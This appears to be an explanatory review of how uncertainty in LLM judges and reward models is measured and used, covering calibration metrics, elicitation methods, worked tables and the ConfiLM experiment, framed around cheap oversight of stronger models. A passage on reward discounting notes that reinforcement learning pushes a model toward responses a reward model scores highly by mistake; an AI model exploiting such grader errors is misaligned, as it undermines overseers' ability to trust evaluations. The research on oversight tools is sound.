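# Using an AI evaluator's own uncertainty to improve its judgments

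## What is an evaluator's uncertainty, and what can it be used for?

Developers of large language models (LLMs) have far more text to grade than people can read. They compare each new model with its predecessor on thousands of prompts, filter training data, and reward models during training for responses that people would prefer. Other models, acting as evaluators, now do much of this grading. An evaluator's uncertainty is an estimate of how likely each of its verdicts is to be wrong. Researchers study it because a good estimate would separate the verdicts that can be accepted from those that need checking.

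Evaluators come in two forms. An LLM judge is a language model that takes a response and written criteria and returns a verdict. Developers either prompt a general model to do this or fine-tune one for it. They train the other form, a reward model, on human preferences, and it outputs a score for a response or a pair of responses without writing any text. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a strategy statement from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat both as inexpensive substitutes for oversight that would cost too much to apply to every output. They expect such judges to typically be weaker than the systems they oversee.

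*An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the two tasks an AI evaluator usually performs. In single-answer grading, the evaluator receives an instruction and one response and returns a number, from 0 to 9 in the paper's experiments. In pairwise comparison, it receives two responses to the same instruction and returns "1", "2" or "tie".

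### Agreement with people as the yardstick

Researchers usually measure a judge by how often its verdicts match human labels. In the best-known result, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts. People agree with each other about as often. *MindTailor* (2026) cites agreement between humans in the same study of about 63% when ties count as a label and 81% when ties are excluded.

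Average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested seventeen evaluators on several benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, picked the response labelled as better in 94.0% of pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, but in only 71.1% of pairs from JudgeBench, which stresses objective correctness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5% and 93.1% on the same two benchmarks. A user can't tell from either evaluator's scores which particular verdicts to doubt.

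The labels contain mistakes too. Li and colleagues had a team member who could not see the labels or verdicts re-examine a sample from HaluEval, a benchmark for judging whether an answer follows from supplied evidence. On 26 of the re-examined answers, both GPT-6 and JEV, a fast commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text, had disagreed with the label. For 24 of those, the evidence did not support the label. Studies in this literature count a verdict as wrong when it disagrees with the label, so mistakes in the labels affect every measure of confidence.

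### Confidence in the verdict and confidence in the response

Published work uses the word "uncertainty" for two quantities that have little to do with each other. Evaluation confidence is the probability a judge assigns to its verdict, such as a 60% chance that answer A is better than answer B. Response confidence is the average probability a model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer it wrote. A judge can be unsure whether A is better even if the model that wrote A gave its tokens an average probability of 95%.

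Xie and colleagues study both evaluation confidence and response confidence. They measure evaluation confidence as the probability of the token that states the verdict, one of several methods in use, and response confidence as the average probability of all tokens in the response. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions, six judges had a mean evaluation confidence of 0.797 in pairwise comparison and 0.654 in single-answer grading. The mean response confidence of six smaller models on the same questions was 0.875. Xie and colleagues suggest that judges are less sure in grading because they lack a second response for contrast. They may be right, but a ten-point scale also spreads probability over more options than a three-way choice, so the gap is weak evidence that grades are less reliable than comparisons.

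### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be assessed for calibration and discrimination. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration: among the verdicts that a judge gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Calibration describes a population of cases and does not guarantee anything about a single case. Discrimination is the degree to which correct verdicts receive higher confidence than incorrect ones. It depends only on how the scores are ordered, so it can be high even when the scores are far from the judge's actual accuracy.

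The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts *N* verdicts into *M* bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, with weights for bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

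$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$ for the two confidences, and half credit for ties:

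$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better.

A judge can have one of these properties without the other. For example, two imaginary judges are both right on 90% of cases. Judge X reports 90% confidence every time, while Judge Y reports 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong.

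| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.086 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0903 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Errors among the least confident 10% of cases | one error in ten, on average | all of them |

Judge X is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies, so it can't be used to choose which cases to recheck. Judge Y is badly overconfident about its mistakes, yet rechecking its verdicts below 97% confidence would catch every error without rechecking any correct ones. Judge Y's expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the bins. It is 0.086 with ten equal-width bins, which group 95% and 99% together, and 0.104 with bins narrow enough to separate them.

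The Brier scores are almost identical, so that number alone is not enough to compare the judges. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Calibration is a penalty for probabilities that differ from the observed accuracy, and resolution is a credit for sorting cases into groups with different accuracy. The uncertainty term, despite its name, is accuracy times error rate, here 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Judge X has no penalty or credit, while Judge Y has a penalty of 0.0903 and a credit of 0.09, which nearly cancel.

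A real model has behaved much like judge X. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) asked language models to assign support tickets to one of eight categories and state a confidence. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples of each category, reported 1.000 on every ticket and was right on 45.9% of them. Gupta then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which uses labelled cases to fit a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. Every 1.000 became 0.480. This nearly eliminated the average error in the probability, but AUROC stayed at 0.500 because no curve can separate cases that start with the same score. Across all eight combinations of model and prompt, recalibration cut ECE from 0.332–0.594 to 0.014–0.049 and moved AUROC by at most 0.007. The same arithmetic applies to a judge, although the task here was classification.

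So calibration is the easier of the two to add afterwards, given labelled cases that resemble those to come. But when Li and colleagues rescaled JEV's probabilities by fitting one parameter per benchmark on a small labelled set, the probabilities for fresh cases improved on HaluEval and got worse on RewardBench and JudgeBench. Faulty labels can also reverse a comparison between evaluators. JEV had a better Brier score than GPT-6 on 3,000 HaluEval answers (0.196 against 0.213), but GPT-6 had the better score on 240 answers with corrected labels (0.032 against 0.062).

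### Where the uncertainty comes from

Low confidence can have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the case itself, as when two poems are about equally good and readers split over them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the judge does not know, such as the date of a match or the rules of an unfamiliar programming language, and more data or a better judge could remove it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard metrics treat both alike, although aleatoric uncertainty calls for abstention and epistemic uncertainty calls for retrieval or further training. Telling the two apart in practice is a harder problem.

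Aleatoric uncertainty limits how confident a judge can justifiably be. If a share *p* of people prefers answer A, two people drawn at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The best possible judge always sides with the majority, so it agrees with a random person with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. If two people agree 81% of the time, then, the best possible judge agrees with one person about 89% of the time. This calculation is rough because it assumes interchangeable annotators and no ties, but it implies that a judge reporting 97% confidence on every ordinary chat comparison is overconfident when single human labels are the standard, even if it always picks the majority's choice.

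Epistemic uncertainty matters most on out-of-distribution (OOD) material, which is unlike the data developers used to train the judge or tune its confidence estimate. For example, news reports about last month's sports results are OOD for a judge trained on everyday instructions. Calibration is relative to a population of cases, so a judge can be well calibrated on the old population and badly calibrated on the new one. Shah and colleagues observe that judges "need to be at their most reliable precisely when entering uncharted waters", because a model under oversight usually behaves well in situations that were common in its training.

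### Uses of the signal, and what each one needs

The mildest use is to show the signal to the judge as additional evidence. Xie and colleagues did this with ConfiLM, a judge they fine-tuned from Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Its prompt contains both responses and a phrase describing how confident each writer was, so the signal is response confidence. During fine-tuning, a judge can learn how well such phrases predict quality. The signal then only needs to rank responses, with less confident ones being worse more often. A judge without that training can only interpret "80% sure" by its ordinary meaning, so the number should also be calibrated.

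Combining several verdicts requires more of the judges' confidence scores. If two judges err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a verdict with probability *p* of being right should get the weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is about 2.2 at 90% and 2.9 at 95%. A judge that is wrong with 95% confidence then outvotes one that is right with 90% confidence. Weighted voting therefore needs calibration, or at least scores that mean the same thing from one judge to the next. Inflating every judge's log-odds by the same factor does not change the winner, but unequal inflation can. Confidence must also vary with accuracy, since equal weights amount to a plain majority vote. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that the confidence of current LLM judges significantly overstates their correctness, and proposes an ensemble of judges partly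 as a remedy.

A system can also use the signal to decide whether to accept a verdict. When confidence is low, the judge may abstain, or the system may escalate the case to a stronger judge, a search tool or a person. Coverage is the share of cases that still get a verdict from the first judge, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. If a team rechecks a fixed share of cases, only the order of the confidence scores matters. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states formally that accuracy on the retained cases stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores.

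Calibration enters when the threshold comes from costs or from a promised error rate. In Gupta's set-up a wrong automatic decision costs 5, a human check costs 1 and a correct decision costs nothing. Accepting the automatic decision pays when

$$5(1-p)\le 1,\quad\text{that is, when } p\ge 0.8.$$

Judge Y never reports confidence below 95%, so this rule accepts all its errors, at an average cost of 0.5 per case. A threshold of 97% would reduce the cost to 0.1 if the human check is always right, but finding that threshold requires labelled cases. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) raises the same objection to reasoning models, arguing that a model without calibrated confidence is not really abstaining below the chosen probability, however often it abstains. Gupta avoided the problem for a conventional text classifier by trying several thresholds on labelled tickets. The threshold with the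 lowest average cost was 0.60, well below the theoretical 0.80, and it cut the average cost on new tickets from 0.763 to 0.472.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures ranking, less useful for deployment than calibration, whereas Li and colleagues call the ranking of errors "what a routing gate needs". These views are compatible, because which property matters more depends on whether a team has labelled cases from the population it will evaluate. With such cases, the team can set the threshold by trial, and its gain depends on how well the uncertainty ranks errors. Without them, it has to rely on the probabilities as given, so they need to be calibrated.

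Using uncertainty to discount a training reward has the strictest requirements. Reinforcement learning trains a model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A simple defence replaces the reward *r* with *r* − λσ, where σ is the reward model's uncertainty, for example the spread among several reward models, and λ sets how cautious to be. The uncertainty has to rank responses correctly, or the penalty falls on the wrong ones. It also has to be the right size in units of reward, because too small a penalty still rewards the mistakes and too large a one steers the model away from anything new. A good ECE on pairwise verdicts does not guarantee that this magnitude is calibrated.

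*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a similar idea, in which an agent defers to a human or makes risk-averse decisions when the reward model is very uncertain. It also suggested using the uncertainty during training to choose which cases people should label next. It cautioned that unfamiliar inputs would require better uncertainty estimates than the deep learning of the time could provide. This limitation matters for reward discounting because training keeps moving the model towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

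## How is a judge's confidence measured, and how well does it predict its errors?

Each of these uses requires a numerical measure of the judge's confidence. Researchers have read it from the probability of the verdict, asked the judge to state it, counted how often repeated verdicts agree, and predicted it from the judge's internal activations. Their access to the judge often determines which method they use. A team that uses a judge through a commercial interface (an API) sees its text and sometimes its token probabilities, but not its activations.

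| Method | Access needed | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | Token probabilities | Nothing extra |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | A few more tokens, or a second short call |
| Agreement over repeated samples | Text only | *N* full verdicts, often 5 to 20 |
| Simulated Annotators | Token probabilities and some labelled comparisons | *N* calls with longer prompts, usually up to 5 |
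| Confusion matrix | Token probabilities | For *n* options, *n* written assessments and *n*² short calls |
| Linear probe | Hidden states and a labelled training set | Almost nothing after training |

### The probability of the verdict token

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one, so the probability of the verdict token can serve as the judge's confidence. For an input $x$ and possible verdicts $y$,

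$$c(x)=\max_y\, p(y\mid x).$$

The judge has already computed this number, so reading it requires no extra computation. But some providers withhold it, and Xie and colleagues left Anthropic's Claude models out of their study for that reason. A reward model writes no tokens, but the logistic function can usually convert the difference between its two scores into a probability. That probability doesn't indicate whether the pair resembles the training data. One way to add that information is to use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a variance with each prediction.

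Xie and colleagues tested nine judges, six of them general-purpose models and three fine-tuned for grading. In pairwise comparison on MT-Bench, the general-purpose models' confidence averaged 0.797, ranging from 0.699 for GPT-4o to 0.908 for Llama2-70B. The judges were comparing two smaller Llama2 models, and Xie and colleagues suspect that Llama2-70B favours writing that resembles its own. Their experiment can't confirm this because the judges saw no pairs from another model family under the same prompt. Llama2-70B may instead assign high probabilities to whatever it decides.

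### Confidence after written reasoning

Many judges now write their reasoning before giving a verdict. When Xie and colleagues asked for reasoning first, GPT-4o's mean confidence on MT-Bench rose from 0.699 to 0.940, and its ties fell from 53.5 to 13 out of 80 comparisons (averaged over both orders of presentation). Across the six general judges, mean confidence rose from 0.797 to about 0.972. The fine-tuned judges fit the same pattern, with means of 0.990 and 0.967 for two Prometheus2 models trained to reason first and about 0.6 for PandaLM-7B, which gives its verdict first.

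Xie and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in uncertainty, because step-by-step reasoning makes the task less ambiguous. That may be part of it, but a simpler mechanism would produce the same numbers. Each token depends on all the text before it, including the judge's own reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "Response A is more accurate", then "A" is almost certain to be the next verdict whether or not the claim is true. With $r$ for a piece of reasoning, the judge's overall probability of a verdict is

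$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r).$$

The probability of the verdict token is only the last factor, computed for the one reasoning $r$ that the judge wrote. Suppose a judge's reasoning favours A on 60% of attempts and B on the other 40%, and the verdict token follows the reasoning with probability 0.98 each time. The token's probability is then 0.98 on every attempt, although the judge's overall probability for A is about 0.60. The token's probability measures how strongly the written reasoning determines the verdict, and it leaves out the uncertainty about which reasoning the judge would write.

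The MT-Bench experiment can't separate the two explanations because it has no human labels to check the verdicts against. Xie and colleagues did collect human labels for Olympic 2024, a set of 220 response pairs about the Paris Olympics. On that set, Prometheus2-7B, which reasons before giving its verdict, had a mean confidence of 0.971 and an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.515. PandaLM-7B had a mean confidence of 0.712 and a slightly better F1 score of 0.560. The model that reasoned first was much more confident but judged no better, although the two models also differ in other ways.

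### What a threshold of 0.8 would accept

Xie and colleagues also sorted the Olympic 2024 verdicts of the six general judges, all of which reasoned before deciding, into bands by confidence. The last column below is not in their paper but follows from the mean confidence. If a share *q* of verdicts have confidence below 0.8, the mean can be at most 1 − 0.2*q*, so a high mean limits how large *q* can be.

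| Judge | Accuracy at confidence below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 and above | Mean confidence | Share at 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.625 | 0.684 | 0.968 | at least 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.625 | 0.721 | 0.986 | at least 93% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.634 | 0.977 | at least 88% |
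| Llama3-70B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.364 | 0.680 | 0.981 | at least 90% |
| Llama2-70B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.267 | 0.579 | 0.973 | at least 86% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.600 | 0.668 | 0.978 | at least 89% |

Accuracy rises with confidence for almost every judge, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the two are positively correlated. They don't report the number of verdicts in each confidence band, but the lower bands must contain few. At most 35 of GPT-4o's 220 verdicts can have confidence below 0.8, and those are spread over four bands. Accuracies such as 0.250 and 0.333 could each come from only three or four verdicts. The trend is probably real because it recurs across judges, but the individual accuracy figures for confidence below 0.8 are very unreliable.

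A team that accepted GPT-4o's verdicts only at a confidence of 0.8 or above would still accept at least 84% of them, and about 32% of those would be wrong. The filter would remove few of the errors. In Gupta's ticket-sorting example, a wrong decision costs 5 and a human check costs 1. At those rates, each accepted verdict would cost 1.58 on average, so sending every case to a person would be cheaper.

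A higher threshold, such as 0.99, might separate the cases better. The five broad bands can't show whether it would, because nearly all the verdicts fall in one of them.

### Asking the judge

Verbalised confidence needs only the judge's text, so it works with every commercial model. The wording of the request varies. *BAS* (2026), a study of how to score language models' confidence, used three versions for short questions. In direct elicitation, the model ends its output with an answer and a number between 0 and 1. In the top-*k* version, it lists its *k* most likely answers with probabilities that add up to 1, which forces it to give the alternatives some weight. In self-reflection, the model answers and then assesses that answer in a later step.

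A model can also state its confidence in words instead of a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) showed each model a question with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose, without any reasoning, from ten phrases ranging from "No chance" (below 0.1) to "Almost certain" (above 0.9). The same formats work for a judge if the verdict replaces the answer.

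The probabilities that judges state are often inaccurate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked thirteen judges for the probability that a given answer was correct, across eight domains including mathematics, coding and summarisation. The eight small open models in the main experiment (1.1 to 7 billion parameters) had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by replying 0.5 to every question. These judges had to give the number immediately, within eight tokens, and some of the correctness labels were based on text overlap with a reference answer, but neither fact is likely to explain such a large gap.

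Larger judges that reason before stating their confidence do better. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that verbalised confidence was often the second-best calibrated of their four methods, ahead of two that needed ten samples per verdict. Calibration improved further when prompts made the judge discuss its uncertainty in hedged language before giving the number.

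### Agreement over repeated samples

Another approach runs the judge several times with some randomness and uses the share of runs that agree as its confidence. This captures uncertainty that is lost in a single piece of reasoning. In the 60/40 example above, about six runs in ten would favour A. The drawback is that every run has to generate a full verdict, including the reasoning.

Xie and colleagues compared this method with the others on MT-Bench, averaging over the six general judges. Mean confidence was 0.797 from the verdict token and 0.773 from verbalised confidence. Agreement gave 0.812 with 5 samples, 0.786 with 10 and 0.760 with 20. They conclude that all the methods show the same patterns, since Llama2-70B has the highest confidence on each. But similar averages don't show that the methods give low confidence to the same verdicts, which is what matters for finding errors.

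The fall from 0.812 to 0.760 probably occurs because the most common verdict in a small sample tends to look more common than it really is. If a judge flips a fair coin between two verdicts, its true agreement is 0.5, but the winning side's average share is 0.69 with 5 samples, 0.62 with 10 and 0.59 with 20. If a team tunes a threshold with 20 samples and later takes only 5 to save money, the threshold will therefore accept too many verdicts.

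Agreement between samples also can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, its samples will agree perfectly whenever one answer is much longer. Radharapu and colleagues found that methods based on repeated samples gave overconfident estimates for Llama judges but could give underconfident ones for Qwen judges.

Semantic entropy, a more elaborate version, groups sampled texts by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied it to judges' written reasoning and found that it mostly performed about as well as token probability and verbalised confidence, but took more compute.

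### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues started from the way researchers check human labels. They collect several people's opinions on each case and trust the label more when people agree. Simulated Annotators imitates this with one judge and several prompts. The researcher takes *K* labelled comparisons from one human annotator, puts them in the prompt as examples, and reads the probability of each verdict on the new case. They repeat this for *N* annotators and average:

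$$c(x)=\max_y\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p\bigl(y\mid x;(x_{1,j},y_{1,j}),\ldots,(x_{K,j},y_{K,j})\bigr)$$

Here $(x_{i,j},y_{i,j})$ is the *i*-th example from annotator *j*, and the judge's verdict is the $y$ with the highest average. If the prompts lead to different verdicts, the average is close to 0.5 and confidence is low. Jung and colleagues set both *K* and *N* to 5 in their main comparison.

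The method was tested on judges that are now several generations old. The table shows results on AlpacaEval, a set of chat instructions, excluding comparisons that people had called a tie.

| Judge and method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, token probability | 0.724 | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4-turbo, verbalised | 0.724 | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4-turbo, examples with random labels | 0.720 | 0.113 | 0.705 |
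| GPT-4-turbo, examples with majority labels | 0.730 | 0.106 | 0.718 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Simulated Annotators | 0.734 | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, token probability | 0.644 | 0.293 | 0.581 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Simulated Annotators | 0.694 | 0.058 | 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B, token probability | 0.618 | 0.374 | 0.457 |
| Mistral-7B, Simulated Annotators | 0.684 | 0.075 | 0.632 |

GPT-4-turbo's token probability and verbalised confidence were equally badly calibrated, but token probability was better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong. Verbalised confidence was barely more useful than chance for choosing which verdicts to recheck. Simulated Annotators more than halved the calibration error and improved the ranking for all three judges. It also raised accuracy by almost seven points for Mistral-7B, whose token probability had ranked errors slightly worse than chance.

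For the row with random labels, Jung and colleagues kept the example comparisons but replaced people's preferences with coin flips. About 85% of the improvement in ECE remained, and more than three quarters of the improvement in AUROC. On TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, random labels still produced about three quarters of the ECE improvement, but almost none of the much smaller gain in AUROC (0.731 for token probability, 0.734 with random labels and 0.755 with real ones). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, with human preferences adding a smaller and less consistent share. Teams that lack labels from individual annotators can use the version with majority labels, which needs only one label per example and performed nearly as well as the full method.

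Jung and colleagues compared using five simulated annotators with using one, in a system that accepts only confident verdicts and aims for 85% agreement with people. Going from one annotator to five raised the share of comparisons that got a verdict from 60.9% to 63.2%, but more than quadrupled the API cost. A single prompt with examples was almost as good for this purpose.

### Arguing for every option

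Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether a verdict survives reasoning that points the other way. Their method works for any judge that picks from a fixed list of *n* options:

1. For each option, the judge receives an instruction to be convinced that this option is correct and to write an assessment that supports it.
2. The researcher pairs each assessment with each option, as if the judge had written that assessment and then chosen that option, and reads the option's token probability. This takes *n*² short calls.
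3. The probabilities fill a table, which Wagner and colleagues call a confusion matrix, with a row for each option and a column for each assessment. With $p_{ij}$ for the probability of option *i* after the assessment that argues for option *j*, the score of an option is its row average:

$$u_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_{ij}$$

4. The verdict counts as low-uncertainty if exactly one option scores above a threshold α and the judge had chosen that option in the first place. Every other verdict counts as high-uncertainty.

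Suppose a judge deciding whether an answer is truthful gives "truthful" a probability of 0.95 after reading an argument for that option and 0.85 after reading an argument against it. The average for that option is 0.90, so the verdict passes a threshold of 0.8. If the judge instead follows whichever argument it read last, and the probability drops to 0.10 after the opposing one, the average is about 0.53 and neither option passes.

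This method directly addresses the problem of commitment to one line of reasoning, because the researcher controls the reasoning. But it takes a lot of computation, with 5 written assessments and 25 short calls for each response on a five-point grading scale. "Black-box" in the title means that the method doesn't need the model's weights or activations, but it does need token probabilities, which rules out some commercial models. The score may also partly measure how easily arguments change the model's verdict. A model whose verdict changes with any argument will look uncertain even when its first verdict was well founded, and one whose verdict rarely changes will look certain.

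Wagner and colleagues tried the method with three open models on five datasets, including TruthfulQA and a set of news summaries, and found that low-uncertainty verdicts were more accurate. They chose α by searching over a range of values. Raising it above 0.5 made the low-uncertainty verdicts more accurate but fewer. Lowering it below 0.5 had the same effect, because a verdict counts as low-uncertainty only if exactly one option passes. With α at 0.2, for example, every other option must average below 0.2.

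### Linear probes

A team that runs the judge on its own hardware can estimate confidence from the judge's internal state. Radharapu and colleagues prompt the judge to reason, describe its uncertainty and then give its verdict. At the last token, they record the hidden state of a middle layer, which is the list of numbers that the layer passes to the next one. They train a linear model to map this list to a probability that the verdict is right, minimising the Brier score on verdicts whose correctness they know. Training doesn't change the judge, and afterwards each estimate takes one run of the judge and a small multiplication.

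They trained and tested their probes on separate parts of the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) dataset. Half of PPE contains objective tasks such as mathematics and coding, and the other half contains people's preferences between chat responses. The table gives the average ECE of six judges, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. Three of the judges are prompted Llama and Qwen models, and the other three are fine-tuned for judging.

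| Method | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.134 (0.074–0.213) | 0.164 (0.120–0.195) |
| Agreement, ten samples | 0.176 (0.130–0.260) | 0.174 (0.071–0.311) |
| Majority vote, ten samples | 0.165 (0.109–0.261) | 0.168 (0.065–0.310) |
| Linear probe | 0.042 (0.018–0.075) | 0.066 (0.039–0.093) |

The probe was the best-calibrated method for every judge on the objective tasks. On preferences, majority voting was slightly better calibrated for the two Qwen judges, but it used about ten times as much compute. The comparison favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on labelled verdicts from the same dataset. Labels can greatly improve calibration without adding any information about individual cases, as they did with Gupta's support tickets. It would be fairer to compare the probe with verbalised confidence recalibrated on the same labels.

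Ranking judgments by how likely they are to be correct is a better test of whether the hidden states contain something new, since recalibration can't improve the ranking. Radharapu and colleagues measured AUROC for seven judges on JudgeBench, which was not in the probes' training data. The probes averaged 0.616, against 0.604 for verbalised confidence and 0.607 for semantic entropy. Verbalised confidence beat the probe for one judge, and for two others the difference was only 0.002. So on this benchmark, the probes find errors about as well as asking the judges how confident they are, and their main advantage is better calibration.

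The same experiment supports the suspicion that token probabilities predict errors poorly after a judge has reasoned. A score based on the judges' maximum token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.525, with five of the seven judges between 0.43 and 0.52. Jung and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.642 for GPT-4-turbo on easier material.

Training a probe also requires verdicts known to be right or wrong, which may not exist for a given domain. A team that retrains its judge may have to train a new probe.

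### Are current models still overconfident?

Most of these measurements come from models that have since been replaced. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the verbalised confidence of fifteen newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some required spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

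The results vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same period, was severely overconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that five of the fifteen models did worse than "calibrated-random" guessing, which has a Brier score of 0.1875. That baseline is misleading because it assumes a guesser that is right only a quarter of the time and always reports 25% confidence, which earns a good score despite the low accuracy. A model that is right 67% of the time and always reports 67% would score 0.221, worse than the baseline, despite perfect calibration. It makes more sense to compare each model with a constant report of its own accuracy *a*, which scores *a*(1 − *a*).

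| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant report of own accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
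| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Three models fail this standard, though Gemini 2.5 Pro does so only narrowly. The best models' confidence helps predict which answers are right. Severe overconfidence is now limited to some models, but these include recent ones.

More reasoning seems to help up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Standard deviations over three runs ranged from 0.006 to 0.016, so only the gap between low effort and the other two settings could be more than noise.

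These are questions with one right answer. Judging is a different task, and the evidence on it is less encouraging. Radharapu and colleagues found that reasoning judges' stated confidence was generally too high on JudgeBench, in line with the overconfidence that Tian and colleagues describe. There is little evidence on the newest models. GPT-6's Brier score of 0.032 on the corrected HaluEval answers is low (good), but it doesn't show that the model's confidence predicts its errors, because a judge that always reported 100% and was wrong on 3.2% of cases would get the same score.

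## Does showing confidence to the judge improve its verdicts?

The simplest way to use a confidence estimate is to put it in the judge's prompt, next to the responses being compared. The main evidence on this idea comes from ConfiLM, a judge that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama3-8B-Instruct to take account of the two writers' confidence in their responses. ConfiLM receives no estimate of whether its own verdict is right, and its verdict tokens still had an average probability of 0.982 on the main test. The experiment therefore tests whether a writer's low confidence helps a judge identify the worse response.

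Xie and colleagues conclude that confidence information "can largely improve" a judge's performance on out-of-distribution material. In their experiment, a judge given this information scored 3.9 points higher on 220 comparisons than an identical judge without it. That result is promising, but several weaknesses in the experiment make it hard to tell whether the confidence information caused the improvement.

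### Building ConfiLM

Xie and colleagues took 150 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions, and had four small open models (Gemma-1.1-7B, InternLM2.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B) answer each one. Pairing the four answers to each instruction gave six pairs, or 900 in total. Two hired annotators chose the better response in each pair, and a third settled disagreements. The team then removed pairs that the annotators agreed were poor or too hard to judge, and balanced the number of verdicts for response 1 and response 2. This left 694 pairs, each with a verdict and a short explanation.

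They replaced each response's confidence with one of ten phrases, because language models can be unreliable with numbers. The phrases run from "Complete doubt" for values below 0.1, through "Neutral" between 0.5 and 0.6, to "Absolute confidence" at 0.9 and above. In one training pair, the responses describe a unique trait of the raccoon. The better response describes the animal's masked face and is labeled "Highly confident". The worse one claims that a raccoon can open and close its eyes while they are closed, and is labeled "Clearly confident".

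So even a nonsensical answer can get a phrase that sounds like praise. This is probably common, because average token probabilities are rarely low. On MT-Bench and the PandaLM test set, the four writers' averages ranged from 0.782 to 0.867, so most of their responses probably fall into the top few grades. ConfiLM therefore has to learn from its training pairs that "Clearly confident" is a relatively bad sign.

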